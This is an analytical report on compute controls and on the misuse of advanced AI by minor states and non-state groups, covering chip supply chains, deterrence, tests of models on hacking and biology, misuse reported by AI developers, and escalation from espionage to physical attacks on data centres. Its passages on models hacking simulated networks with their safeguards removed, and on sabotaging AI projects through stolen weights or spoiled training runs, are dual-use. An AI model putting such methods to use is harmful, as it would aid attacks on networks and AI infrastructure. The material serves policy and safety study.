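# Compute controls against misuse of transformative AI by minor states and non-state groups

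## The actors, the technology and the idea of controlling computing power

Compute controls are laws, licences and technical measures that limit who can obtain or use large amounts of computing power for artificial intelligence (AI). Most of this computing power, or "compute", comes from specialised chips in data centres. The best-known controls are the American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, which date from October 2022, and much of the writing on the subject concerns those two countries. The same measures affect non-state groups and some 190 other states. Some of these might use a powerful AI system to make a weapon or break into computer networks. Others might attack a rival's AI programme out of fear, or be attacked themselves.

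### The actors

Transformative AI means AI that would affect the economy and military power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. No one knows when it will arrive. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal writes that many leaders of AI laboratories expect models to keep improving as they grow. If they are right, AI that surpasses people in every field could be three to five years away. Segal adds that other researchers are more sceptical.

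The United States and China lead in AI compute. Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI hardware, estimates in its data collection *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. That leaves about 18 per cent for the rest of the world.

A minor state is any state other than those two. The term refers only to a country's position in AI, so it covers Japan as well as nuclear-armed states such as France, Pakistan and North Korea. A middle power is a minor state with enough wealth, industry or diplomatic weight to bargain with the two leaders, such as South Korea, India or the United Arab Emirates. Scholars have never agreed on a definition of a middle power. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that some definitions use military and material strength, while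 others use regional influence or how a state describes itself. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, singles out "technological swing states", middle powers with both technical capacity and the freedom to deal with either side.

A non-state group is an organisation that is not a government. Examples include Islamic State, criminal gangs that lock hospitals' computers for ransom, and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

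Some authors call the dangerous members of both categories "rogue". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), for instance, refers to "rogue states like North Korea". The word is a judgement on conduct and gives little information about means, which matter a good deal for compute controls. A government has territory, power stations and diplomats who can sign a lease, whereas a cult may have a warehouse and a credit card.

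### Training, inference, weights and FLOP

Suppose a program guesses the rent of a flat by multiplying the floor area by one number and the distance from the city centre by another, then adding the results. Those two numbers are the model's weights. They start out arbitrary, so the first guesses are bad. During training, the program guesses the rent of a flat whose true rent is known, adjusts both weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this with other flats. Once the weights have settled, the owner can use the program to guess the rent of a new flat, which is called inference.

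One guess takes two multiplications and one addition, three operations in all, and one correction takes about six more. Training on 1,000 flats a hundred times over therefore takes about 900,000 operations, while each later guess takes three. Engineers call one operation a FLOP, for floating-point operation, and they measure a training run by its total FLOP and a chip by its FLOP per second.

Large language models work the same way, but with text instead of flats and billions of weights or more instead of two. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They also assume that an H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022 and now the standard chip for comparisons, delivers about 30 per cent of its rated speed in practice. At that rate, training GPT-4 would have taken a single H100 about 2,100 years, or 20,000 of them about forty days.

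Running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it. One copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, Sastry and colleagues write, although serving millions of customers at once takes so many copies that inference uses most of the world's AI compute. A model's weights are numbers, and those of a large language model fit on a few hard drives. Anyone with a copy can run or alter the model without asking its developer. Some developers invite this by publishing "open-weight" models, which anyone may download.

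### How a chip reaches a data centre

An AI chip begins as a set of design files. Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and companies such as Nvidia and AMD have tens of thousands of employees. Nvidia is by far the largest designer. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts its share of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025 at over 66 per cent. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei also design AI chips.

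Most chip designers own no factory and send their design files to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all of the world's leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC starts from wafers, discs of very pure silicon usually 30 centimetres across, and prints circuits on them with patterned light, a process called lithography. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds machines that can print with it.

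The processor needs memory that can supply data fast enough. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make this high-bandwidth memory by stacking memory chips. TSMC then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025, that memory then became the bottleneck, and that all three memory makers have effectively sold out. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron, which *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists among Nvidia's partners, assemble the packaged chips into servers for data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft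 and Oracle own over 70 per cent of global AI compute. All of them except Meta rent out part of what they own.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, an economist's study of the chain, Akimitsu (2026) compared market concentration at its steps using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The index adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

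| Step | Leading share, from Akimitsu | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software | three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
| Silicon wafers | five firms, 90% | not available |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Taiwan, 92% | not available |
| High-bandwidth memory | largest of three firms, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
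| Cloud services | three firms, 63% | 1,410 |

The cloud row covers all cloud services, so it is only a rough guide to rented AI chips. Still, the contrast is large, and it matters for anyone who wants to keep chips from a particular buyer. A customer turned away by one cloud company can try another, while a chipmaker turned away by ASML has no other supplier.

The United States does not control every chokepoint in the chip supply chain. The Netherlands and South Korea are minor states, and American rules on lithography or memory work much better with their help. Further up the chain, China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that chipmakers need, and in 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States. China also has its own, smaller chip industry, built around Huawei. A state that the United States refuses to supply might turn to it, but Epoch AI expects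 Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

### Why compute is easier to control than data or code

AI developers need data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Sastry, Heim and their seventeen co-authors, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, argued that compute is the one a government could control, and gave four reasons.

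Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the largest data centres cover several football fields and need permits and power lines. Outsiders can assess such a site from a distance. Epoch AI, for example, estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that satellite images do not show what a building's computers are doing, which in most data centres includes plenty of work unrelated to AI.

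Computing power is also excludable: whoever has the chip can keep others from using it. While one customer is using a chip, nobody else can have that computing time, and an intruder loses access as soon as the owner notices and cuts the connection. Data and algorithms are much harder to restrict. The American government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, a method of encryption, and failed because anyone can copy a published idea. The same is true of model weights once they leave the developer's machines.

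The third property is that compute is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connections, so a rule can set a threshold. They have no comparable measure of talent. The fourth is that the supply chain is concentrated, so a regulator needs the cooperation of a handful of firms instead of having to watch thousands.

Sastry and colleagues describe three ways a government could use this hold. The first is visibility, or seeing who has compute and what they do with it. Cloud companies could report their largest customers, and an international registry could record where each advanced chip goes. The second is allocation, which could mean giving university laboratories or poor countries cheap access to compute, or withholding chips from a state the government distrusts. The third is enforcing rules. For example, chips built to connect with only a few others would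 be hard to assemble into a cluster for a forbidden training run.

The same paper estimates that data-centre AI chips made up about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so controls on them can leave phones, cars and office computers alone. It also predicts that the controls will become less effective as better algorithms and hardware reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and suggests that they may do more to delay a capability's spread than to prevent it.

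Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, reply that the most capable models will still come from the few developers with the most chips, as long as extra compute keeps improving performance. That is reassuring if the concern is who builds the best model, but less so if the concern is a terrorist group, which needs only a model good enough for its purpose.

### The comparison with uranium

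Writers on compute controls often compare chips with fissile material, the uranium or plutonium used in nuclear weapons. Sastry and colleagues liken a chip to a centrifuge, a data centre to an enrichment plant, and a trained model to the enriched product. Both technologies have civil and military uses, and both depend on costly equipment from few makers. Some steps in the chip supply chain have only one manufacturer, whereas each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59. Those who make the comparison hope to borrow the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists as material accounting, inspections, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite images.

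The comparison with uranium holds much better for the factories than for the chips themselves. Border detectors can pick up radiation from uranium, but they can't find chips this way. Enriched uranium also lasts more or less indefinitely, whereas leading chips drop out of frontier training a median of about four years after release, according to Epoch AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that this favours controls, because a state cannot outlast an embargo by stockpiling state-of-the-art chips. That is true, but an old chip can still run everything it could run when it was new.

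Inspectors looking for diverted AI chips would also have to search a much larger legitimate market than nuclear inspectors do when looking for a bomb's worth of material. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, nearly all for ordinary business. If one in a thousand were diverted, that would be 20,000 chips, as many as in the forty-day cluster above, though they would be of mixed types and hard to bring together.

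Computing power, unlike uranium enrichment, can be rented by the hour over the internet, and much of the AI industry works roughly this way. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, mostly rent their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. Foreign customers can also rent chips without the chips crossing a border, and in April 2026 Epoch AI still described such renting by Chinese customers as generally lawful under American export rules. The most serious difference is that a trained model can be copied. Someone who steals its weights avoids the whole cost of training, whereas a stolen bomb design is of little use without the nuclear material.

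### Four ways to obtain a dangerous capability

An actor that wants help with a pathogen, say, or with breaking into a bank's network, can therefore go about it in four ways:

1. Buy or smuggle chips, and train or run a model on them at home.
2. Rent chips from a cloud company, perhaps in another country. The company can ask who the customer is, and can cut the service off.
3. Get hold of somebody else's weights, by downloading an open-weight model or stealing a closed one, and run them on a modest number of chips.
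4. Use somebody else's running model through an ordinary account. This takes no AI chips at all, and the main obstacles are the developer's safeguards and its power to close the account.

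## Why small states and non-state groups matter in AI scenarios

In most scenarios about transformative AI, two governments, or two laboratories backed by governments, race to build the strongest model, and the outcome depends on who gets ahead and whether they can strike a deal. This is a fair simplification when the question is who builds the strongest model, since most AI compute is in the United States or China. But it leaves out minor states and non-state groups, which can misuse AI, disrupt the race between the leaders, or host chips or pass them on to others.

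Basu (2026) reported in *Anthropic report* that an operation linked to Iran used Claude, Anthropic's model, to help target US naval forces. The operators did not need their own data centre.

The Netherlands has already altered the AI race between the United States and China. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has since 2019 withheld the licence that ASML needs to ship extreme ultraviolet machines to China, so Chinese chipmakers have had to use older equipment. A hostile act could change the race much faster. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that AI may make attacks harder to trace, and that an attack of unknown origin raises the risk of escalation between great powers. If a small state or non-state group crippled an American data centre during the race, the US government might well suspect China first.

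The same paper imagines a conduit in Singapore, a facility that buys AI chips under a valid licence and then illegally sends them to China. American officials have since investigated a real Singapore company, Megaspeed, over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips.

### Why deterrence works less well on them

Deterrence means threatening to hurt an attacker so badly that the attack would not be worth it. It works only if the defender can identify the attacker and hit something the attacker cares about losing. The United States and the Soviet Union met these conditions during the Cold War. Radar could show where a missile came from, both countries had cities to lose, and neither leadership wanted to die.

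Hackers and poisoners can be hard to identify. Malicious software that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces pointing to North Korea, but American and British authorities later blamed Russian military intelligence. In 1984 a religious commune in Oregon made 751 people ill by contaminating restaurant food with salmonella. Health officials attributed the outbreak to careless food handlers, and the commune's role emerged a year later, after its leader fell out with his deputies.

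Some groups also have no territory to threaten, such as a ransomware gang whose members live in four countries and meet online. A government can threaten the countries where the members live, but that helps only if those countries know about the gang and can stop it.

Others accept or even expect their own destruction. Aum Shinrikyo taught that an apocalyptic war was near. It attacked the Tokyo subway while expecting a police raid, so the prospect of punishment seems to have hastened the attack.

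These arguments are much stronger for cults and terrorists than for minor states. Hendrycks and colleagues class "terrorist groups and small pariah states" together as rogue actors, but North Korea has a capital, an army and a ruling family that wants to survive, so it can probably be deterred from releasing a pathogen. It has not been deterred from theft, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that it has taken billions through computer intrusions and stolen cryptocurrency. Investigators have often identified the thieves, but no government wants to start a war over these thefts.

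### From restraining intent to limiting capability

Hendrycks and colleagues propose treating different actors differently. They expect the great powers to restrain one another through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states sabotage any rival AI project that threatens to dominate them. The threat of sabotage gives a government less reason to start such a project. This deterrence assumes that the government can weigh costs and benefits, and that its rivals have told it what would provoke them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such warnings lose much of their value if an extremist faction obtains a large stock of AI chips.

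Because such a faction's intentions are hard to predict or influence, the paper focuses on limiting its capabilities. Governments would track chips and stop smuggling, developers would guard their models' weights, and AI companies would build safeguards and check their customers. The precedent is how governments have handled nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, but both backed the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. The United States and China might find a similar shared interest in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists.

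Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that export controls on chips substantially limit what rogue actors can do. They rely on a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the compute used to train a model and its results on standard tests. This correlation is good evidence that a group with few chips cannot train a leading model, but it has no bearing on whether the group can use a model someone else has trained.

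### The vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, but it has no way to uninvent a technology.

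Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes a large industrial plant. Physicists in the 1930s could not have known this. If a nuclear explosion had required only common materials and a modest workshop, Bostrom argues, some person or group would soon have destroyed a city, and others would have followed. Among billions of people, a few would always be willing to do it, out of hatred, ideology, madness or a wish to extort money. He calls them the "apocalyptic residual".

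Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population. He calls the present condition semi-anarchic because states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, the world cannot reliably solve its collective problems, and people's motives vary widely. He considers the hypothesis plausible but does not claim to have proved it.

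The urn metaphor leaves out the defences that inventors also produce, such as vaccines, detectors and better locks. Whether a technology is a black ball depends on which of these already exist when it arrives. One remedy Bostrom considers is constant surveillance of everyone, to stop even the last determined individual, but he acknowledges how badly a government could abuse it. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* treats this abuse as a risk in its own right, because surveillance introduced to stop rogue users of AI could expand until it supports a totalitarian state.

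Controls on chips look mild by comparison. They are meant to create a bottleneck for dangerous AI like the one that happens to exist for nuclear weapons, so that governments can monitor a few thousand large buildings rather than the world's eight billion people.

### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose that 1,000 groups would each like to cause a catastrophe, and that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of managing it in a given year. Any one group then fails with probability 0.999. If the groups succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 0.37. The chance that at least one succeeds is the remaining 63 per cent. For N groups with a yearly probability p, the formula is

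1 − (1 − p)^N

So a risk that would look negligible in any one group is more likely than not to occur in at least one of them. This result changes considerably when the inputs vary.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 independent groups, 0.1% each | 63% |
| 500 independent groups, 0.1% each | 39% |
| 100 independent groups, 0.1% each | 10% |
| 10 independent groups at 10% each, 990 at zero | 65% |
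| 1,000 groups behind a shared obstacle that gives way in one year out of ten; 1% each in that year, otherwise zero | 10% |

The total is almost the same whether all 1,000 groups have the same probability or ten dangerous groups carry all the risk. How the risk is distributed matters a great deal for policy, though, because a police force can watch ten groups much more closely than a thousand.

Whether the groups' chances are independent matters far more. In the last row, each group still has an average yearly chance of 0.1 per cent, but the same obstacle, such as the lack of a good enough model, holds them all back. Though the chance of a catastrophe in any given year falls to 10 per cent, about ten groups succeed at once in the year when the obstacle is removed. AI could well produce this pattern, because one leaked model would help every group in the same week.

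Nobody has measured p, but history suggests that it has been well below 0.1 per cent. No non-state group has killed a million people in an attack in the past fifty years. If the yearly chance of such an attack had been above 6 per cent, fifty years without one would have been less than 5 per cent likely. With 1,000 groups, a yearly chance of 6 per cent corresponds to a p of about 0.006 per cent. AI would have to raise p at least sixteenfold from that level to produce the 63 per cent in the example. The evidence on whether it can do so differs between hacking and biology.

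### What tests of hacking have found

The British government's AI Security Institute tests leading models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model must break into without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute reported that the model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

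The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak route planted for the model to find. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, December 2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken in on every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

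*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the attacker. The models ran without the safeguards that normally make them refuse to help with hacking. The network had automated defences but no security staff watching it. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, although they had no passwords. But the network was smaller than most companies' networks, so it had fewer ways in, and the institute regards the result as the minimum the models can do.

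Any small state or non-state group can afford $168, so the remaining barrier is access to the model without its safeguards. OpenAI offers its more permissive version only to approved security professionals. How long that barrier lasts depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In 2026, the AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

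Real systems are still harder than simulations. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had a success rate of 39 per cent on "hard" challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any "elite" challenges, the top category.

### Attacks that have already happened

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and government bodies, and had demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. It also reported that North Koreans had relied on Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at large American companies, and that their salaries helped to fund their government. However, OpenAI reported in October 2025 that attackers were mostly using AI to speed up familiar methods, and were not gaining new offensive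 abilities from its models.

In September 2026, Google warned that AI was giving attackers with few resources the reach of a nation state (Townsend, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, 2026). Two months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving from simple prompts to teams of AI agents that work on their own. Google's analysts believe one case was the first cyberattack that AI carried out from beginning to end. The attackers' system reportedly used several AI agents to search for weaknesses in widely used software and break into computers, without a person directing any stage (Otto, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, 2026). Data on one of its servers indicated that French media, entertainment and education websites were targets.

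Google did not name a group or state. It inferred that the attackers spoke Russian from comments in their code, which is weak evidence because anyone can write comments in Russian. The tools also left many traces. Automated attackers may therefore be easy to notice but hard to identify, and deterrence requires identifying them.

Google also counted 22 zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025. The rise is consistent with AI helping attackers find flaws, but the count includes flaws that people found without AI.

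Anthropic's report of September 2026 covers operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude misuse report*, lists spying, weapons software and attempts to copy Claude's abilities, with links to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. Anthropic notes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that these are the most notable cases and do not represent typical misuse. Apart from one case of copying, the operations involved only models weaker than the company's strongest.

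Reports like these cannot show how common misuse is. A company sees what happens on its own service and chooses which cases to publish. It cannot see how criminals use models they run on their own computers, and the system in Google's November case used some such models.

### Does AI help novices with biology?

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 per cent. Each group had only about ten people, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

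A larger study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with the internet alone. Scores from experts who had only the internet were available for four sets of problems, and the novices with language models did better than the experts on three of them.

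Making a pathogen also requires laboratory work, where the results have been quite different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, attempting tasks that together resembled a virologist's work. Of those with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

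The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. So the trial rules out a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but not a moderate one, and the models of late 2026 are considerably stronger.

### The obstacles that remain

Sceptics have long argued that a weapon requires more than written instructions, and the laboratory trial supports them. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, plenty of money and years to work, but its attempts at biological weapons are not known to have killed anyone. It turned to sarin, and its attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. An AI system might have diagnosed some of the cult's technical mistakes, but it would have had more trouble with tasks such as buying materials without attracting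 attention and keeping a large conspiracy together.

Few groups want to kill on a very large scale. Criminals want money, and most political groups want supporters, territory or concessions, which a massacre would prevent them from getting. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher at RAND, argued in the 1970s that terrorists cared more about drawing a large audience than about killing many people. He revised this view after the attacks of September 2001, but groups that want mass killing are still rare. In the formula above, N should count only those groups, and it may be closer to ten than to a thousand. If each of ten groups has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the total yearly chance is about 1 per cent.

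Defenders can use the same AI tools as attackers, and sometimes get them earlier. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a government case study, describes how the British government is testing leading models in its own cyber defence. A company that uses AI to find a flaw before criminals do can repair it before they exploit it.

How much this helps depends on how quickly the defender can act. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a web browser receives frequent updates, whereas a power station or waterworks may run the same software for decades because it can't stop for repairs or the software's maker has gone out of business. The delay is worse in biology, since a new pathogen can spread while researchers are still looking for a treatment. They therefore favour wide access to technologies that mainly help defenders, and restrictions on those that mainly help attackers and could cause a catastrophe.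 A model that finds software flaws helps both sides, because a browser company can send out a repair overnight but a waterworks that can't is left exposed.

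## How an AI gap can lead to armed conflict

A government that is falling behind in AI might attack the leader's programme before the gap widens, or a leading government might attack a smaller state that is catching up. Either would be a preventive attack, made because the attacker expects to be in a weaker position later. Such attacks are puzzling because war does so much damage that two governments should usually be able to find a deal both prefer to fighting.

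### Why states fight when they could bargain

Suppose two states dispute territory worth $100 billion. The stronger state has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side $10 billion. On average, war would leave the stronger state with $70 billion and the weaker one with $10 billion. Both would do better under any peaceful division that gives the stronger state between $70 billion and $90 billion, such as an 80 to 20 split.

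*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational states sometimes miss such deals. One is that states have private information about their own strength and determination, and a motive to exaggerate both. If the weaker state in the example wrongly puts its chance of winning at 50 per cent, it expects $40 billion from a war. The stronger state will give up no more than $30 billion, so they fight.

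States also face commitment problems, which arise when one side cannot guarantee that it will keep its word. The weaker state might accept its $20 billion share today. But if its rival will soon be almost certain to win a war, the rival can then demand the rest, and no court can stop it. Fearon argued that preventive war happens because the rival cannot credibly promise not to use its growing power later, not because of the growth alone.

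Fearon considered a third reason for war, that some prizes, such as a holy city, cannot be divided. He found it less convincing because states could draw lots for such a prize. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that these cases are commitment problems too, since the loser of the draw could still go to war.

### Why AI makes promises harder to believe

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, IAPS researcher Delaney applies Fearon's two reasons for war to AI. Satellite images of a data centre give rivals little idea of what its models can do, and Delaney expects rivals to know even less as developers keep their best models for internal use. Spies inside the leading project would make a government less likely to misjudge what its rival has.

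The commitment problem is more serious. Delaney considers artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. A country that developed it alone might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all other states. Delaney puts the chance of this at more than 50 per cent. Ordinary treaties survive partly because a government that breaks one loses trade and allies. A government with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore these losses, so its rivals have little reason to trust promises it made before gaining that advantage.

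Delaney stresses that most governments would much prefer a rival's superintelligence to a war if the rival could guarantee that it would share the wealth and leave other countries alone. This is why assurances and shared access matter so much in proposals for agreements with smaller states.

### When an attack is worth the risk

A two-period model makes the reasoning more exact. A weaker state values permanent independence at 1. The period before its rival gains a decisive advantage accounts for 1 − d of this value, and the period afterwards for d. Attacking the rival's project now lowers the weaker state's payoff by c and succeeds with probability p. If the attack succeeds, the state keeps its independence permanently, so the attack is worth p − c.

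If the weaker state waits, the most its rival can offer is to leave it alone for the first period, which is worth 1 − d. An attack after that would succeed only with a lower probability, p′, and would be worth p′ − c. The rival will then have no reason to concede more than this, whatever it promised earlier. So the weaker state attacks now if

p − c > (1 − d) + d(p′ − c)

The last bracket counts as zero when it is negative, because the weaker state would not attack if it had more to lose than to gain.

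| Case | d | p | p′ | c | Value of attacking | Value of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | attack |
| Weaker means of sabotage | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | wait |
| No loss of strength later | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.28 | wait |
| Heavier retaliation | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 | wait |
| Rival's advantage further off | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | wait |

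The state in the starting case attacks even though it will probably fail, because waiting is worse. An attack becomes attractive when a state is about to lose much of its strength, which agrees with Powell's finding that large, rapid shifts in power drive states into preventive war.

The weaker state's chance of stopping the project, p, depends on its means of sabotage. A small country with excellent hackers, or with missiles that can reach the project's site, may have a higher p than a large country with neither. The size of the state's economy or army does not appear in the formula and matters mainly through c, because a large country can better withstand or deter retaliation.

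The model makes an attack look more attractive than it usually would be. It treats success as permanent, though the owner of a wrecked data centre can rebuild it. It also includes only one rival, while a minor state that feared AI domination would have to stop both the American and the Chinese projects, because stopping only one might let the other win. If the state had a 30 per cent chance of stopping each project, and the two outcomes were independent, its chance of stopping both would be 9 per cent, and the attack's expected value would be negative.

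### The ladder from spying to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the sabotage threatened under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) into an escalation ladder, with steps of increasing severity. Each government would know what its rivals might do next, and would be less likely to mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war.

| Step | Examples from Hendrycks and colleagues | Minor states that could do it |
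|---|---|---|
| Espionage | reading developers' messages, breaking into their phones | many |
| Covert sabotage | stealing weights, spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often | those with skilled hackers or an insider |
| Overt cyberattack | disabling data centres or power plants, deleting code | the same states, if they accept being identified |
| Physical attack | striking data centres or the power plants that supply them | those with drones, missiles or agents within reach |
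| Wider hostilities | attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI | mainly those with nuclear weapons |

The lower steps are easy to take. Hendrycks and colleagues write that one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack is enough to spy on most AI companies. Training runs often fail without any interference, so a developer may attribute a sabotaged run to bad luck. Building a data centre underground would protect it against missiles, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and rivals could sabotage the site during that time.

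It is less clear that threats of sabotage would deter anyone. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States in the lead and China as the possible saboteur:

1. China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70 per cent likely, in Delaney's estimate).
2. If so, China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage (60 per cent).
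3. If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. Delaney notes that the same reasoning applies to other rivals, and that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage the leader because it cannot compete in AI.

For most minor states, the third claim is much weaker. Delaney's 60 per cent relies on a determined China and on American reluctance to fight a major war. Iran or Venezuela could not frighten the United States in this way, and an open threat would invite the Americans to strike first. A minor state that wanted to slow a leader would therefore do better to sabotage the project in secret, but MAIM deters only if each government knows what its rivals are prepared to do. Minor states can climb much of the ladder, but they are more likely to use it for attack than for deterrence.

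### Data centres under fire in 2026

Delaney doubted that China would go as far as physical attack, partly because bombing a rival's civilian AI projects was far outside accepted conduct. Two wars have since weakened that reason.

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. Iran was retaliating against a joint American and Israeli military campaign. According to the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, this was the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*). The strikes knocked out two of the three "availability zones" in Amazon's UAE region, which are separate groups of buildings designed so that customers can carry on if one group fails.

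*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that banking, payments and delivery apps failed across the region after the strikes. Iran's Fars News Agency called the Bahrain strike deliberate and linked it to such centres' support for the enemy's military and intelligence work. The American armed forces use Amazon's cloud service, AWS, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks, but it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected any military computing.

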